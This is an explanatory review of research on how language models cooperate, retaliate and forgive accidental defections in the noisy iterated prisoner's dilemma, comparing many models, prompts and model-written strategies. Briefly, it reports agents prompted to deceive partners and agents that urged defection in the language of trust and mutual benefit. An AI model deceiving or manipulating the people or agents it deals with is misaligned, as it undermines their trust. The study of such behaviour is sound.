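Of the other four models in the study, Anthropic's Claude 2 defected in eight rounds against the partner that defected once, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in one, and Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 in none. But the more tolerant models did not reciprocate better. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected against anyone, even a program that always defected. Text-davinci-003 and Claude 2 each defected nine times against the program that always cooperated. Only GPT-4 both cooperated with the program that always cooperated and defected against the one that always defected.

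Akata and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's response depended on the wording. They relabelled the moves, changed their order, replaced points with dollars or coins, added cover stories and lengthened the game. GPT-4 stayed unforgiving almost every time. When they varied the labels and units, both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds, except in two versions that used coins.

Information about the partner had more effect. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which raised its score to 95. The warning about mistakes, an idea the researchers borrowed from Fudenberg and colleagues, brought GPT-4 back to cooperation in round 3. GPT-4 treated a defection as a possible mistake only when the prompt raised that possibility.

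These findings are about an old model, and at least one related result has not held for later models. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the game had some chance of ending after each round, it defected in every round, even if the chance was very small. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, gave similar information to GPT-4o and four other models, and it did not make them defect in this way.

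### Five models' answers after each possible outcome

Pal and colleagues tested each model without an opponent, by describing one previous round and asking for its next move. They did this 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes of that round, and also asked 50 times for an opening move. In the prompt, they used the conventional payoffs, called the moves L and R, and said only that the game had "several rounds". They asked for a single letter with no explanation. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

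| Model | Round 1 | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | One-step grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

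A player using the Forgiver rule, (1, 0, 1, 1), defects only after its partner has exploited it. The name is confusing here because the player always punishes a lone defection. It forgives only by cooperating again after mutual defection. It also cooperates after exploiting its partner, which is closer to making amends.

Four of the five models never cooperated after CD, in a combined 200 answers. If forgiveness means cooperating immediately after a partner's defection, only Llama showed any. But recovery from an accidental defection also depends on what the defector does next and on what both players do after mutual defection. GPT-4o's answers are grim in all three situations, while Claude's and GPT-5's are unforgiving only after CD.

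Llama's tolerance may have little to do with forgiveness. When Pal and colleagues described a game with only one round, Llama cooperated in all 50 trials, although it had no future cooperation to protect. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 always defected in that game, and Gemini cooperated 8 times.

The differences between the models would not show in a game without errors. Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other, with the full history in the prompt. When the prompt said that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When it said exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of each of its games, while the others still cooperated throughout. GPT-4o's grim rule was never triggered because no opponent defected before the last round.

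### How one sentence changes the rule

Pal and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt and repeated the questions. With "Try to get more points than the other agent", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defected in every trial, and GPT-5 did so in all but 2 of 250. Llama still cooperated in round 1 and after mutual cooperation. With "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models defected almost constantly.

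Those instructions call for competition, so the result is not surprising. "Maximize your own number of points" is more revealing because the original prompt already defined a player's reward as its total points. Claude still went from Forgiver to defecting in every trial. Gemini and GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, and then in fewer than a third of trials. GPT-5 and Llama kept cooperating after mutual cooperation every time. Researchers often add a sentence like this to make the goal clear, but for some models it could leave no cooperation for an accident to disrupt.

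Other sentences made most of the models more forgiving. With "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit", Claude and GPT-4o, which had never cooperated after CD before, did so in all 50 trials, and GPT-5 did so in 30. "Think about fair outcomes" raised Gemini's count from 0 to 48 and lowered Llama's from 13 to 0, but hardly affected Claude, GPT-4o or GPT-5. With "Be a saint", Llama again never cooperated after CD, while the other four models always did.

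The payoffs also mattered. In one version, mutual cooperation earned 10 points each, mutual defection earned 1, and defecting against a cooperator earned 11. GPT-4o then cooperated after mutual defection in 47 of 50 trials, which makes its rule close to win-stay, lose-shift. Even GPT-4o is therefore not grim in general, because its grim answers came from one prompt with one set of payoffs.

### Recovery after one tremble

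The next table is a new calculation that uses Pal and colleagues' counts to estimate how each rule would perform after an error. They did not study errors themselves. The calculation assumes that both players use the rule inferred for the same model, and it treats each count as a probability, so 27 out of 50 becomes 54%. Recovery time is again measured to the next round of mutual cooperation, assuming no further errors. The last two columns give long-run payoffs under trembles.

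| Rule inferred for | Recovery time in rounds | Payoff at 1% noise | Payoff at 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.2 | 2.94 | 2.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 | 2.96 | 2.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5 | 2.78 | 2.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No recovery without another error | 2.74 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4o | Almost none, even with errors | 1.04 | 1.37 |

If agent A defects by accident under GPT-5's rule, agent B always defects in the next round, while A cooperates with probability 0.54. If A also defects in that round, both agents cooperate in the following one. If A cooperates, the agents swap roles, and A retaliates next. The agents take an average of 1/0.46, or about 2.2, rounds to reach mutual defection, and one more to return to cooperation.

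Under Llama's rule, the pair usually returns to cooperation without passing through mutual defection. B forgives with probability 0.26 and A almost always cooperates, so the pair has about a one-in-four chance of recovering each round. Under Gemini's rule, the pair falls into mutual defection almost at once and has trouble getting out. Each player then cooperates with probability 0.42, so both cooperate in the same round only about 18% of the time. When only one cooperates, the other exploits it, and the pair nearly always returns to mutual defection.

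Two players using Claude's rule alternate like a tit-for-tat pair. B defects to punish A while A cooperates to make amends, and in the next round they swap roles. Any single error ends the alternation. If noise turns the intended defection into cooperation, both players have cooperated. If it turns the intended cooperation into defection, both have defected, and the rule makes both cooperate next. Such an error takes an average of about 50 rounds to occur at 1% noise and between 5 and 6 at 10%.

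A pair using Claude's rule therefore spends half of a very long game alternating, whatever the noise rate. The average payoff is 2.75 − ε, so it approaches 2.75 as errors become very rare. Tit-for-tat earns 2.25 because an error can also leave its players stuck in mutual defection. At 10% noise, Claude's rule earns slightly more than GPT-5's. GPT-5's rule recovers sooner, but it does so through mutual defection, which gives a pair the lowest combined payoff.

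GPT-4o's rule is one-step grim trigger, which almost never returns to cooperation after a defection in self-play. A more generous partner could not restore cooperation either, because the rule keeps defecting until noise changes one of its own moves.

With fifty trials, these estimates are rough, especially for Gemini. The confidence interval for Gemini's answers after mutual defection gives a recovery time of about 6 to 18 rounds. For GPT-5, the interval for its answers after DC gives about 3 to 4 rounds.

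The models also might not behave as though they drew a new random move each round. Pal and colleagues chose settings intended to make the answers nearly deterministic, including a temperature of 0 for every model except GPT-5. If GPT-5 tended to give the same answer throughout a game, some of its games would recover in two rounds and others would alternate until the next error, so the average of 3.2 would describe neither kind of game.

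### When the prompt contains more history

The calculation also assumes that a model that sees the whole game would respond only to the last round. Pal and colleagues tested a small departure from this assumption by showing the models the previous two rounds, and several of the rules changed.

The new answers give quite different recovery times for the same accident. Llama's recovery time falls from 3.9 rounds to about 1.2 because in 38 of 50 trials it now forgives a defection that follows mutual cooperation. GPT-5's rises to about 5.7 rounds. A pair following Gemini's rule no longer recovers, because Gemini always defects after two rounds of mutual defection, and a pair that reaches this point keeps defecting.

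The change in Claude's answers is more surprising, because it was much less forgiving with two rounds of history than with one. With one round, its rule looked like Forgiver, and it always cooperated after mutual defection. With two, it did so unless its partner had exploited it in the earlier round, in which case it always defected. After the accident, the two players would alternate between rounds in which both defect and rounds in which only one does, and would never return to mutual cooperation without another error. Claude even defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before.

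Information about the game's length has a similar effect. When Pal and colleagues told the models that the interaction would end with probability 0.01 after each round, Claude's answers stayed the same, but Llama's changed to match one-step grim trigger exactly. GPT-5 cooperated more often after exploiting its partner, in 43 trials rather than 27. This change would slow recovery in self-play from about 3 rounds to about 8, because the player who made the mistake cooperates more often while its partner is still retaliating, and the pair takes longer to reach the mutual defection from which the rule recovers.

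None of the prompts mentioned errors. Akata and colleagues' result with GPT-4 suggests that a warning about errors might have changed the answers after CD, but Pal and colleagues' data cannot show by how much. The experiments also included no real accidents. The question about DC stated that the model had chosen to defect in the previous round and did not suggest that anything had changed its move.

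*The Memory Curse* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt that one-round answers predict behavior in a full game. It compares the same models with short and long histories and argues that longer recall erodes their intention to cooperate. Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B were more resilient. They cooperated consistently, and in their written reasoning they often treated cooperation after an early defection as a signal that could repair trust. This fits the answers Llama gave when Pal and colleagues showed it two rounds, but not its grim answers when they mentioned an ending.

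### Forgiveness in longer games

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, recorded the moves language models made in tournaments where the models and ten standard strategies played each other. Better performers gained places in the next phase. The prompt contained up to 20 past moves, the chance that the game would end after each round, and instructions to maximise total score and give reasoning before each move.

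The table gives the percentage of occasions on which three models cooperated after a partner had exploited them.

| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending, standard strategies | 15.5% | 3.4% | – |
| 25% chance of ending, standard strategies | 18.5% | 1.7% | – |
| 10% chance of ending, random player kept in the field | 23.4% | 11.0% | – |
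| 10% chance of ending, mostly language models | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

In the last tournament, all three models met the same mix of opponents. After being exploited, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated about seven times as often as Gemini. It also cooperated most often after exploiting its partner, at 64.7% of the time, compared with 32.3% for GPT-4o mini and 15.9% for Gemini.

These percentages are harder to interpret as rates of forgiving an accident. GPT-4o mini's figure tripled between the first tournament and the last, although the chance of a match ending was the same in both. Its opponents had changed, and a model that reads the history may respond differently to a partner that had always cooperated before than to one that keeps defecting. The percentages combine both situations. Pal and colleagues similarly describe such figures as cumulative statistics of behavior, not the strategies the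 models were using. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

They interpret the third row as evidence that the models adapted to a noisy environment by forgiving more. But the only noise came from a player that chose its moves at random. The models may have cooperated more often after CD in that tournament because they discounted the random player's defections, or because they met a different mix of partners. The higher rate is not evidence that the models excused a cooperative partner's mistake.

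The tournaments suggest that language models are not uniformly grim. They also show that a model's developer is a poor predictor of how forgiving it is. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving model after CD in Payne and Alloui-Cros's experiments, while its later Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated after CD when Pal and colleagues prompted it without a framing sentence. Different prompts and histories may explain part of the difference.

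A larger study, *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, ICML 2026), analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and also reports marked differences in forgiveness and exploitation between model families. The same instruction to be "rational" moved some families in opposite directions. After observing a model in 5 to 10 situations, the researchers could predict its behaviour in new ones, but on average these predictions explained about half of the variation. An experimenter can therefore learn something about a model from a few test questions, but not enough to assume how it will respond to an accidental defection.

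Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models that were given the full history of play. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, including the first, while the full GPT-5 always opened with cooperation in Pal and colleagues' experiment. Low cooperation does not show that a model is unforgiving, since a model that defects from the start has no cooperation to restore. Any general claim about how language models respond to a first defection has to account for models that are almost never cooperating when one occurs.

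Recovery also depends on the player who defected, and newer models differ in how they try to make amends. *From Apology to Action* (2026) let agents apologise and transfer points to a partner. After exploiting its partner, GPT-5.5 paid compensation in 29 of 30 trials, and mutual cooperation followed every time. Gemini paid in only 8 of 30, with the same result. In 13 trials, Claude apologised without paying, though it had not exploited its partner, and mutual defection followed in all of them. The study does not establish that the payments caused the cooperation. Some agents also recommended the defecting move in the language of trust and mutual benefit, which is a good reason to measure forgiveness by a model's moves rather than by what it writes.

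### Why random defectors are a poor test

Some evidence on forgiveness comes from games against partners that defect at random. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against a program that cooperated with a fixed probability in each round. They varied this probability and repeated each setting 100 times. Llama 3 behaved much like grim trigger, cooperating consistently only when its opponent always did. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did not retaliate even against opponents that cooperated less than 30% of the time.

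A random partner that cooperates 90% of the time defects as often as one that always tries to cooperate but fails 10% of the time because of trembles. The right response to both is to defect, because neither reacts to what the other player does. With the conventional payoffs, defecting against a partner that cooperates with probability p earns 1 + 4p points a round on average, and cooperating earns 3p. At p = 0.9, that is 4.6 points compared with 2.7.

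Forgiveness has no practical value against a partner that moves at random, because the partner is just as likely to cooperate in the next round if the model retaliates. Llama 3's refusal to cooperate therefore raised its score, and the tolerance of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 lowered theirs. Against a tit-for-tat partner that defected by accident, the same refusal would prolong the retaliation, and one act of tolerance could end it. A model could defect steadily against a random partner and still forgive a tit-for-tat partner's accident, if it can tell the two apart.

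## How strategies written by language models perform when moves are flipped

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced accidents, which Pal and colleagues' experiment lacked, by flipping moves at random in matches of 1,000 rounds. The players were programs, each following a strategy that a language model had written beforehand.

### From written strategy to program

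Willis and colleagues chose this method because language models can be poor at picking one move at a time. Earlier research found that they sometimes miss simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. Writing a strategy in advance lets the model plan the whole game, and people can inspect and test the strategy before they use it.

GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies in ordinary language, each with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. GPT-4o then translated all the strategies, including Claude's, into Python so that differences in coding ability would not affect the comparison. The researchers fixed bugs by hand when it was clear what the strategy was meant to do, and otherwise replaced the strategy.

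They also compared three styles of prompt. The Default prompt explained the game and asked for a strategy. Refine had the model criticise its Default strategy and rewrite it. Prose described a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade rules, and asked for a plan. It then explained the game and asked the model to adapt the plan to it.

For each model and prompt style, there were 25 strategies for each of three attitudes, or 75 in total. All 75 played each other in a tournament with the conventional payoffs, which the researchers repeated 20 times. In the noisy matches, each player's move had a separate 10% chance of flipping, so a match contained about 200 flipped moves.

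Without noise, the cooperative strategies written with the Default prompt cooperated with each other in at least 99% of rounds. They tended to open with cooperation and then play much like tit-for-tat, and the neutral strategies were almost the same. The aggressive strategies typically opened with defection. Against each other, they cooperated in 30% of rounds if GPT-4o had written them and 21% if Claude had.

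### Payoffs between cooperative strategies

The table shows the average points per round when two cooperative strategies by the same model met.

| Model | Prompt style | No noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Default | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o | Refine | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o | Prose | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Default | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Refine | 2.86 | 2.05 |
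| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prose | 2.64 | 2.51 |

The matches were long enough to compare these figures with the long-run payoffs at the same noise rate, which are 2.89 for two players who always cooperate and 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. Flipped moves therefore lower a pair's payoff by 0.11 points a round even if neither player reacts to them. Any further loss comes from how the strategies respond, and with the Default prompt it was 0.27 points for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Claude.

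GPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 2.62, close to what two win-stay, lose-shift players earn. If they had all been plain tit-for-tat, they would have fallen to 2.25, so at least some of them must have had a way to end a series of retaliations.

Claude's strategies average 2.07, less than the 2.25 that players would earn by tossing a coin for every move. A tit-for-tat pair also earns 2.25 and ends up in mutual defection in a quarter of rounds. The payoffs imply that Claude's strategies defect mutually more often. At 10% noise, a pair averages 2.89 in rounds where both players intend to cooperate, 2.41 where their intentions differ and 1.29 where both intend to defect. To average 2.07, both must intend to defect in 30–51% of rounds, which produces actual mutual defection in 31–42%. Willis and colleagues put mutual defection at about half of rounds, which is a little too high because noise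 turns some intended defections into cooperation.

So on average, Claude's strategies turned accidents into mutual defection more often than tit-for-tat would. The average does not show whether all pairs did badly or only some. If 54% of pairs had played like generous tit-for-tat and 46% had defected permanently, the average would also have been 2.07.

The losses may have occurred because Claude's strategies, unlike GPT-4o's, often compared their total score with the opponent's. An accidental defection puts the other player five points behind. A strategy that retaliates until the scores are level would then prolong the run of defections, especially if its opponent does the same. Willis and colleagues noted this difference between the models but did not test whether it explained the losses.

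### Describing the game as a real-world situation

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategy (the Refine prompt) gave almost the same payoffs under noise as the Default prompt for both models. The Prose prompt raised GPT-4o's payoff under noise from 2.62 to 2.74, which is what two generous tit-for-tat players get. It raised Claude's from 2.07 to 2.51.

Claude's Prose strategies earned 0.44 points more under noise than the Default strategies did. This is better evidence of their robustness than their loss of only 0.13 points when noise was added, which makes them look more robust than they were. They earned just 2.64 points without noise, so they were already defecting against each other fairly often and had less cooperation to lose.

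Willis and colleagues suggest that Claude understood accidental defections better when it thought about a realistic situation. That is plausible, but the Prose prompt also changed the aggressive strategies. Under noise, these earned 2.19 against each other, compared with 1.51 with the Default prompt, and all three attitudes performed almost equally well. The Prose prompt may simply have led Claude to write more moderate strategies, regardless of the attitude requested.

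### How noise changed which attitude took over

Willis and colleagues also wanted to know which attitude would spread if people copied whatever worked. They used a Moran process, a standard model of selection in a small population. Their population had 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. A player drew a strategy at random from the 25 for its attitude before every match. The process repeats three steps:

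1. Every player plays every other player, and each adds up its points.
2. The process picks one player to copy. A player with twice as many points is twice as likely to be picked.
3. The copy replaces a player chosen at random.

The process stops when all 12 players have the same attitude. If scores had no effect, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the players, so an attitude that starts with four of the 12 would take over 33% of the time.

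With Claude's Default strategies, noise raised aggressive takeovers from 4% to 15%. In a population that starts with four players of each attitude, average payoffs imply that noise raises the chance that the first player copied is aggressive from about 23% to 29%. This chance rises because the cooperative and neutral players earn much less from each other, while the aggressive players' own scores hardly change. A small increase like this builds up over many rounds of copying.

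The next table gives the percentage of runs in which the aggressive attitude took over. Each percentage comes from 100 runs. In the last two columns, eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, so the percentage expected by chance is 67%.

| Model and prompt style | Equal start, no noise | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
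| GPT-4o, Refine | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, Prose | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 14% | 17% | 41% | 61% |

Aggressive takeovers were more common with noise in eleven of the twelve comparisons, although some of the increases are too small to mean much with 100 runs. Only one result with noise is above the level expected by chance, and only slightly. Noise mostly reduced the disadvantage that aggressive strategies had without it, rather than giving them an advantage.

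### Does noise hide aggression?

Willis and colleagues propose that the shift occurs because "noise can mask aggression". An opponent who breaks a run of cooperation in a game without errors must be trying to exploit the other player, but when errors are possible, the defection might be an accident. The other player then has less reason to retaliate, so a mildly aggressive strategy can defect more without being punished.

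If this is right, aggressive strategies should earn more from cooperative opponents when there is noise. With the Prose prompt, their payoff against cooperative strategies did rise, from 2.29 to 2.53 for GPT-4o and from 2.24 to 2.42 for Claude. But it fell from 2.18 to 2.02 for Claude's Refine strategies, which had the largest increase in takeovers from an equal start.

In that case, a better explanation is that the cooperative strategies did worse against each other. Their payoff fell from 2.86 to 2.05, which left all three attitudes with nearly equal scores. Selection therefore didn't strongly favor any of them, and the aggressive attitude won about as often as it would by chance. Cooperative strategies that cope badly with accidents are enough to explain this result, without any hidden aggression.

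In *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies* (2010), strategies evolved directly, without a language model. Populations evolved towards cooperation when players could predict their opponents well enough, and towards defection when they could not. The Moran process above is more limited because it can only change how common each attitude is, not produce new strategies.

The one exception to the trend is GPT-4o's Default strategies with an aggressive majority, where takeovers fell from 66% to 59%. A change of this size could be chance, but the payoffs also shifted in favor of cooperation. Without noise, the best response to an aggressive opponent was aggression, which earned 1.81, compared with 1.55 for cooperation. With noise, aggression earned 1.52 and cooperation 1.69. Accidents harmed aggressive players more when they played each other, and these matches matter most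 when aggressive players are the majority.

In the noisy tournaments, aggressive strategies never outscored cooperative ones against the same type of opponent, with either model or any prompt style. So someone choosing an attitude for their agent would have had no reason to choose the aggressive one.

### Four newer models

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It kept the same noise rate, match length and population size but used 500 runs per condition. Each model also coded its own strategies, so differences in coding ability may have affected the results.

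The table shows how often the aggressive and cooperative attitudes took over from an equal start with the Default prompt. The neutral attitude took over in the remaining runs.

| Model | Aggressive, no noise | Aggressive, noise | Cooperative, no noise | Cooperative, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 49% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 49% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 42% | 35% |
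| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 53% | 47% |

From an equal start, noise made aggressive takeovers more common in all twelve combinations of model and prompt style. Averaged over the three styles, cooperative takeovers fell least for Claude Sonnet 4.6, by about 6 percentage points, and most for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, by about 15. Most of GPT-5.4 Mini's drop came from its Refine strategies, whose cooperative takeovers fell from 70% to 42%.

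The Prose prompt did not protect cooperation in these populations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini all lost somewhat more cooperative takeovers with Prose than with Default. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose greatly improved payoffs but reduced the loss only from 12 points to 9, partly because it also made the aggressive strategies more successful.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost an average of 6 points, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar calculates that the difference is less than one standard error (z ≈ 0.9), mainly because the older model's figure comes from far fewer runs, and does not treat the improvement as established. Rerunning Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same conditions would be a cleaner test, but Zúñiga Bolívar decided against it because adding one experiment to settle one result would have departed from the planned design.

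The comparison also depends on which outcome is counted. With the Refine prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative takeovers rose slightly under noise, from 39% to 41%, but its aggressive takeovers also rose, from 23% to 29%. Both gains came at the expense of the neutral attitude. Since neutral strategies play almost like cooperative ones, the rise in aggressive takeovers is probably the better measure of harm. By that measure the newer Claude did worse, with an average rise of 17 points compared with 12, though this difference could also be due to chance. Under noise, the two models had similar rates of aggressive takeovers, at 27% and 23% of runs.

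Running the process 500 times makes the percentages more precise, but every run draws on the same 25 strategies for each attitude. If a model wrote another 25, the results could differ by more than the sampling error suggests. Zúñiga Bolívar therefore limits the conclusions to the strategies tested. Zúñiga Bolívar also corrected the study because Gemini 3.1 Pro's original Prose and Refine sets contained only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. Rerunning the experiment with full sets changed the most common outcome for one of them but did not change the main conclusions.

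### Measuring forgiveness in written strategies

Neither study counted how often a strategy cooperated after an opponent's accidental defection. Takeover rates are a poor substitute because cooperative strategies may do worse either by retaliating too much against each other or by forgiving aggressive opponents too readily.

Under noise, the cooperative strategies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote with the Default prompt earned only 2.07 against each other, and aggressive opponents earned only 1.45 against them. These payoffs suggest that the strategies were hard to exploit but retaliated too much. With the Prose prompt, the cooperative strategies earned 2.51 against each other, but aggressive opponents earned 2.42 against them, so the strategies' greater tolerance seems to have also benefited players who defected on purpose.

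Because the strategies are programs, researchers could measure forgiveness directly by giving each program a history with a single flipped move and recording what it does next. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used a similar method for group dilemmas. They ran 9,216 model-written programs through all 5,461 possible histories of opponents' moves in four-player games of up to seven rounds. They measured how cooperative and varied the programs were, not how they recovered from errors, but the same method would work for accidents in a two-player game. In their simulations of groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate without any flipped moves, so a population that turns selfish is not necessarily responding to noise.

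A program's response to an accident is also fixed before the match begins. It can react to anything its author anticipated, including a long series of retaliations, but it cannot revise its rule in round 500 if the rule is working badly. A model playing live could, though it could also misread the history or apply its plan inconsistently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.07 therefore measures how well it planned for errors, and its live play might have been better or worse.

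How much the models knew about the noise matters too. Zúñiga Bolívar's correction mentions separate "noise-aware" sets of strategies, which suggests that the models wrote new strategies for the noisy games after learning that moves could go wrong. The difference between the noisy and noiseless results would then reflect both the errors and the warning. If Willis and colleagues did the same, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below tit-for-tat even though it knew that accidents would happen. In Akata and colleagues' live game, by contrast, GPT-4 needed only a warning about mistakes to resume cooperating.

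## How language models tell an accident from a betrayal

GPT-4 resumed cooperating when its prompt mentioned mistakes, but the prompt did not include how common they were. Whether a defection was probably accidental or probably deliberate depends on that rate and on the partner's earlier moves, and Bayes' rule combines the two.

### The probability of an accident

Let p be the probability, before a round, that the partner intends to cooperate. If the partner then defects, the probability that it did so by accident is

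pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)).

The earlier example assumed that ten good rounds had left agent B 95% sure that its partner was cooperative. One way to derive such a figure is to suppose that a cooperative partner has a 5% chance in each round of turning hostile, after which it always tries to defect. After every move, B updates p, its probability that the partner is still cooperative. At 10% noise, a cooperative move multiplies the odds by nine, and a defection divides them by nine. Before the next round, B lowers p by a twentieth because the partner may have just turned.

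After ten cooperative rounds, p is about 94%. If the partner defects in round 11, the probability that this was an accident is 0.094 / (0.094 + 0.051), or 65%. Suppose B excuses the defection and keeps cooperating, but the partner defects again in rounds 12 and 13. The table gives the probability that each of the three defections was an accident, at three noise rates.

| Noise rate | First defection | Second in a row | Third in a row |
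|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |
| 10% | 65% | 15% | 2% |
| 20% | 78% | 41% | 14% |

At 1% noise, even the first defection is probably deliberate, because partners turn hostile more often than their moves go wrong. At 10% noise, B should attribute one defection to accident, but not three. This calculation holds only if B cooperated throughout, because if B had retaliated in round 12, a tit-for-tat partner would have defected in round 13 without being hostile.

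Under these assumptions, a long record is little more informative than a short one. A player that started with even odds would reach the same 94% after three cooperative moves, and another seventy would not raise it. After the three defections, three cooperative moves would bring p back to 87%.

The answer changes if partners never change strategy. Suppose B's partner is equally likely to be one that always intends to cooperate or one that tosses a coin for every move. After ten cooperative rounds at 10% noise, the odds are 357 to 1 in favor of the steady cooperator. Each defection divides those odds by five, so after three in a row they are still almost 3 to 1, and B should treat all three as accidents. Whether B should excuse a third defection therefore depends on whether partners can change strategy, which B can't determine from the noise rate or the record alone.

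A player also has to decide how much evidence justifies punishment. In *Test-then-Punish*, Jordan (2026) analyses players who agree to mix their moves in fixed proportions but can see only the moves that result. Each player keeps testing whether the other's moves fit the agreement, and punishes permanently once the evidence of a breach is strong enough. If the players are patient enough, this strategy can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone. The proof sets aside very improbable histories, such as a run of bad luck for an honest player.

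In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, the threshold for punishing involves a similar trade-off. At 10% noise, a player who punishes the first defection will wrongly punish a cooperative partner after ten rounds on average. A player who waits for three defections in a row will make that mistake only about once in 1,110 rounds, but will let every exploiter defect at least three times before punishing them.

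A language model has to infer from the evidence what kind of partner it has, then use that belief to choose a move. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines both steps in a model's written reasoning. The model's move was related to its conclusion about the opponent's type and to how early in the reasoning it settled on that conclusion. In most games, the model was more likely to choose the best move when it had identified the opponent correctly.

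Against a random opponent, however, the model identified the type with an accuracy of only 0.26 but still chose the best move with probability 0.87, because steady defection is a safe response to uncertainty. A model can therefore make the right move without identifying why its partner defected. The model also identified grim trigger poorly and had the same bias towards defection against it, which was harmful there because one defection ends cooperation for good.

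### Gemma with and without messages

Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave models another source of evidence by letting partners explain themselves in some games. Gemma agents played games of 30 rounds in which noise flipped 10% of moves. The agents did not know how long the game would last. Some had a neutral prompt. Others had a benevolent prompt, which told them to value the partner's payoff as much as their own, or a deceptive one, which put their own payoff first and allowed them to mislead the partner. Each pairing of these types played 15 games with messages and 15 without. In the games with messages, each agent wrote one sentence after choosing its move, which the partner could read before choosing its next move.

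The researchers compared the agents' play with a library of known strategies by checking which ones would have made the same choices given each game's history. Without messages, neutral agents most resembled harsh variants of tit-for-tat, including one that punishes each defection twice and one that keeps punishing for three rounds. With messages, the closest matches included Omega tit-for-tat, which breaks up alternating retaliation, and a variant that retaliates only if the partner has defected in more than 10% of rounds, a threshold that happens to equal the noise rate.

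The probability that a neutral agent returned to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 0.09 without messages to 0.22 with them. The 95% confidence intervals (0.05 to 0.14 and 0.18 to 0.27) do not overlap. Even 0.22 is low, since two agents returning independently at that rate would both do so in the same round less than 5% of the time. Messages probably helped more than this calculation implies, because they let the agents return together.

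These probabilities describe the end of a breakdown, so they don't measure how often an agent excused a first defection after a run of cooperation. If they were calculated from executed moves rather than intended ones, noise alone would explain the 0.09, because it turns a tenth of intended defections into cooperation.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe one game of each kind in detail, and neither clearly shows an agent recognising an accident. In the silent game, the trouble began in round 6, when one agent defected on purpose to "probe the opponent's strategy". The two then retaliated out of step. By round 20, both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end.

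In the game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting this round but hoped both could cooperate afterwards, and both cooperated in round 18. The researchers interpret this message as marking the recent exchange as a tremble, but it reads more like an offer to start again, because the agent had announced its defection. Messages may have helped mainly by coordinating the return to cooperation, whether or not either agent understood what had gone wrong.

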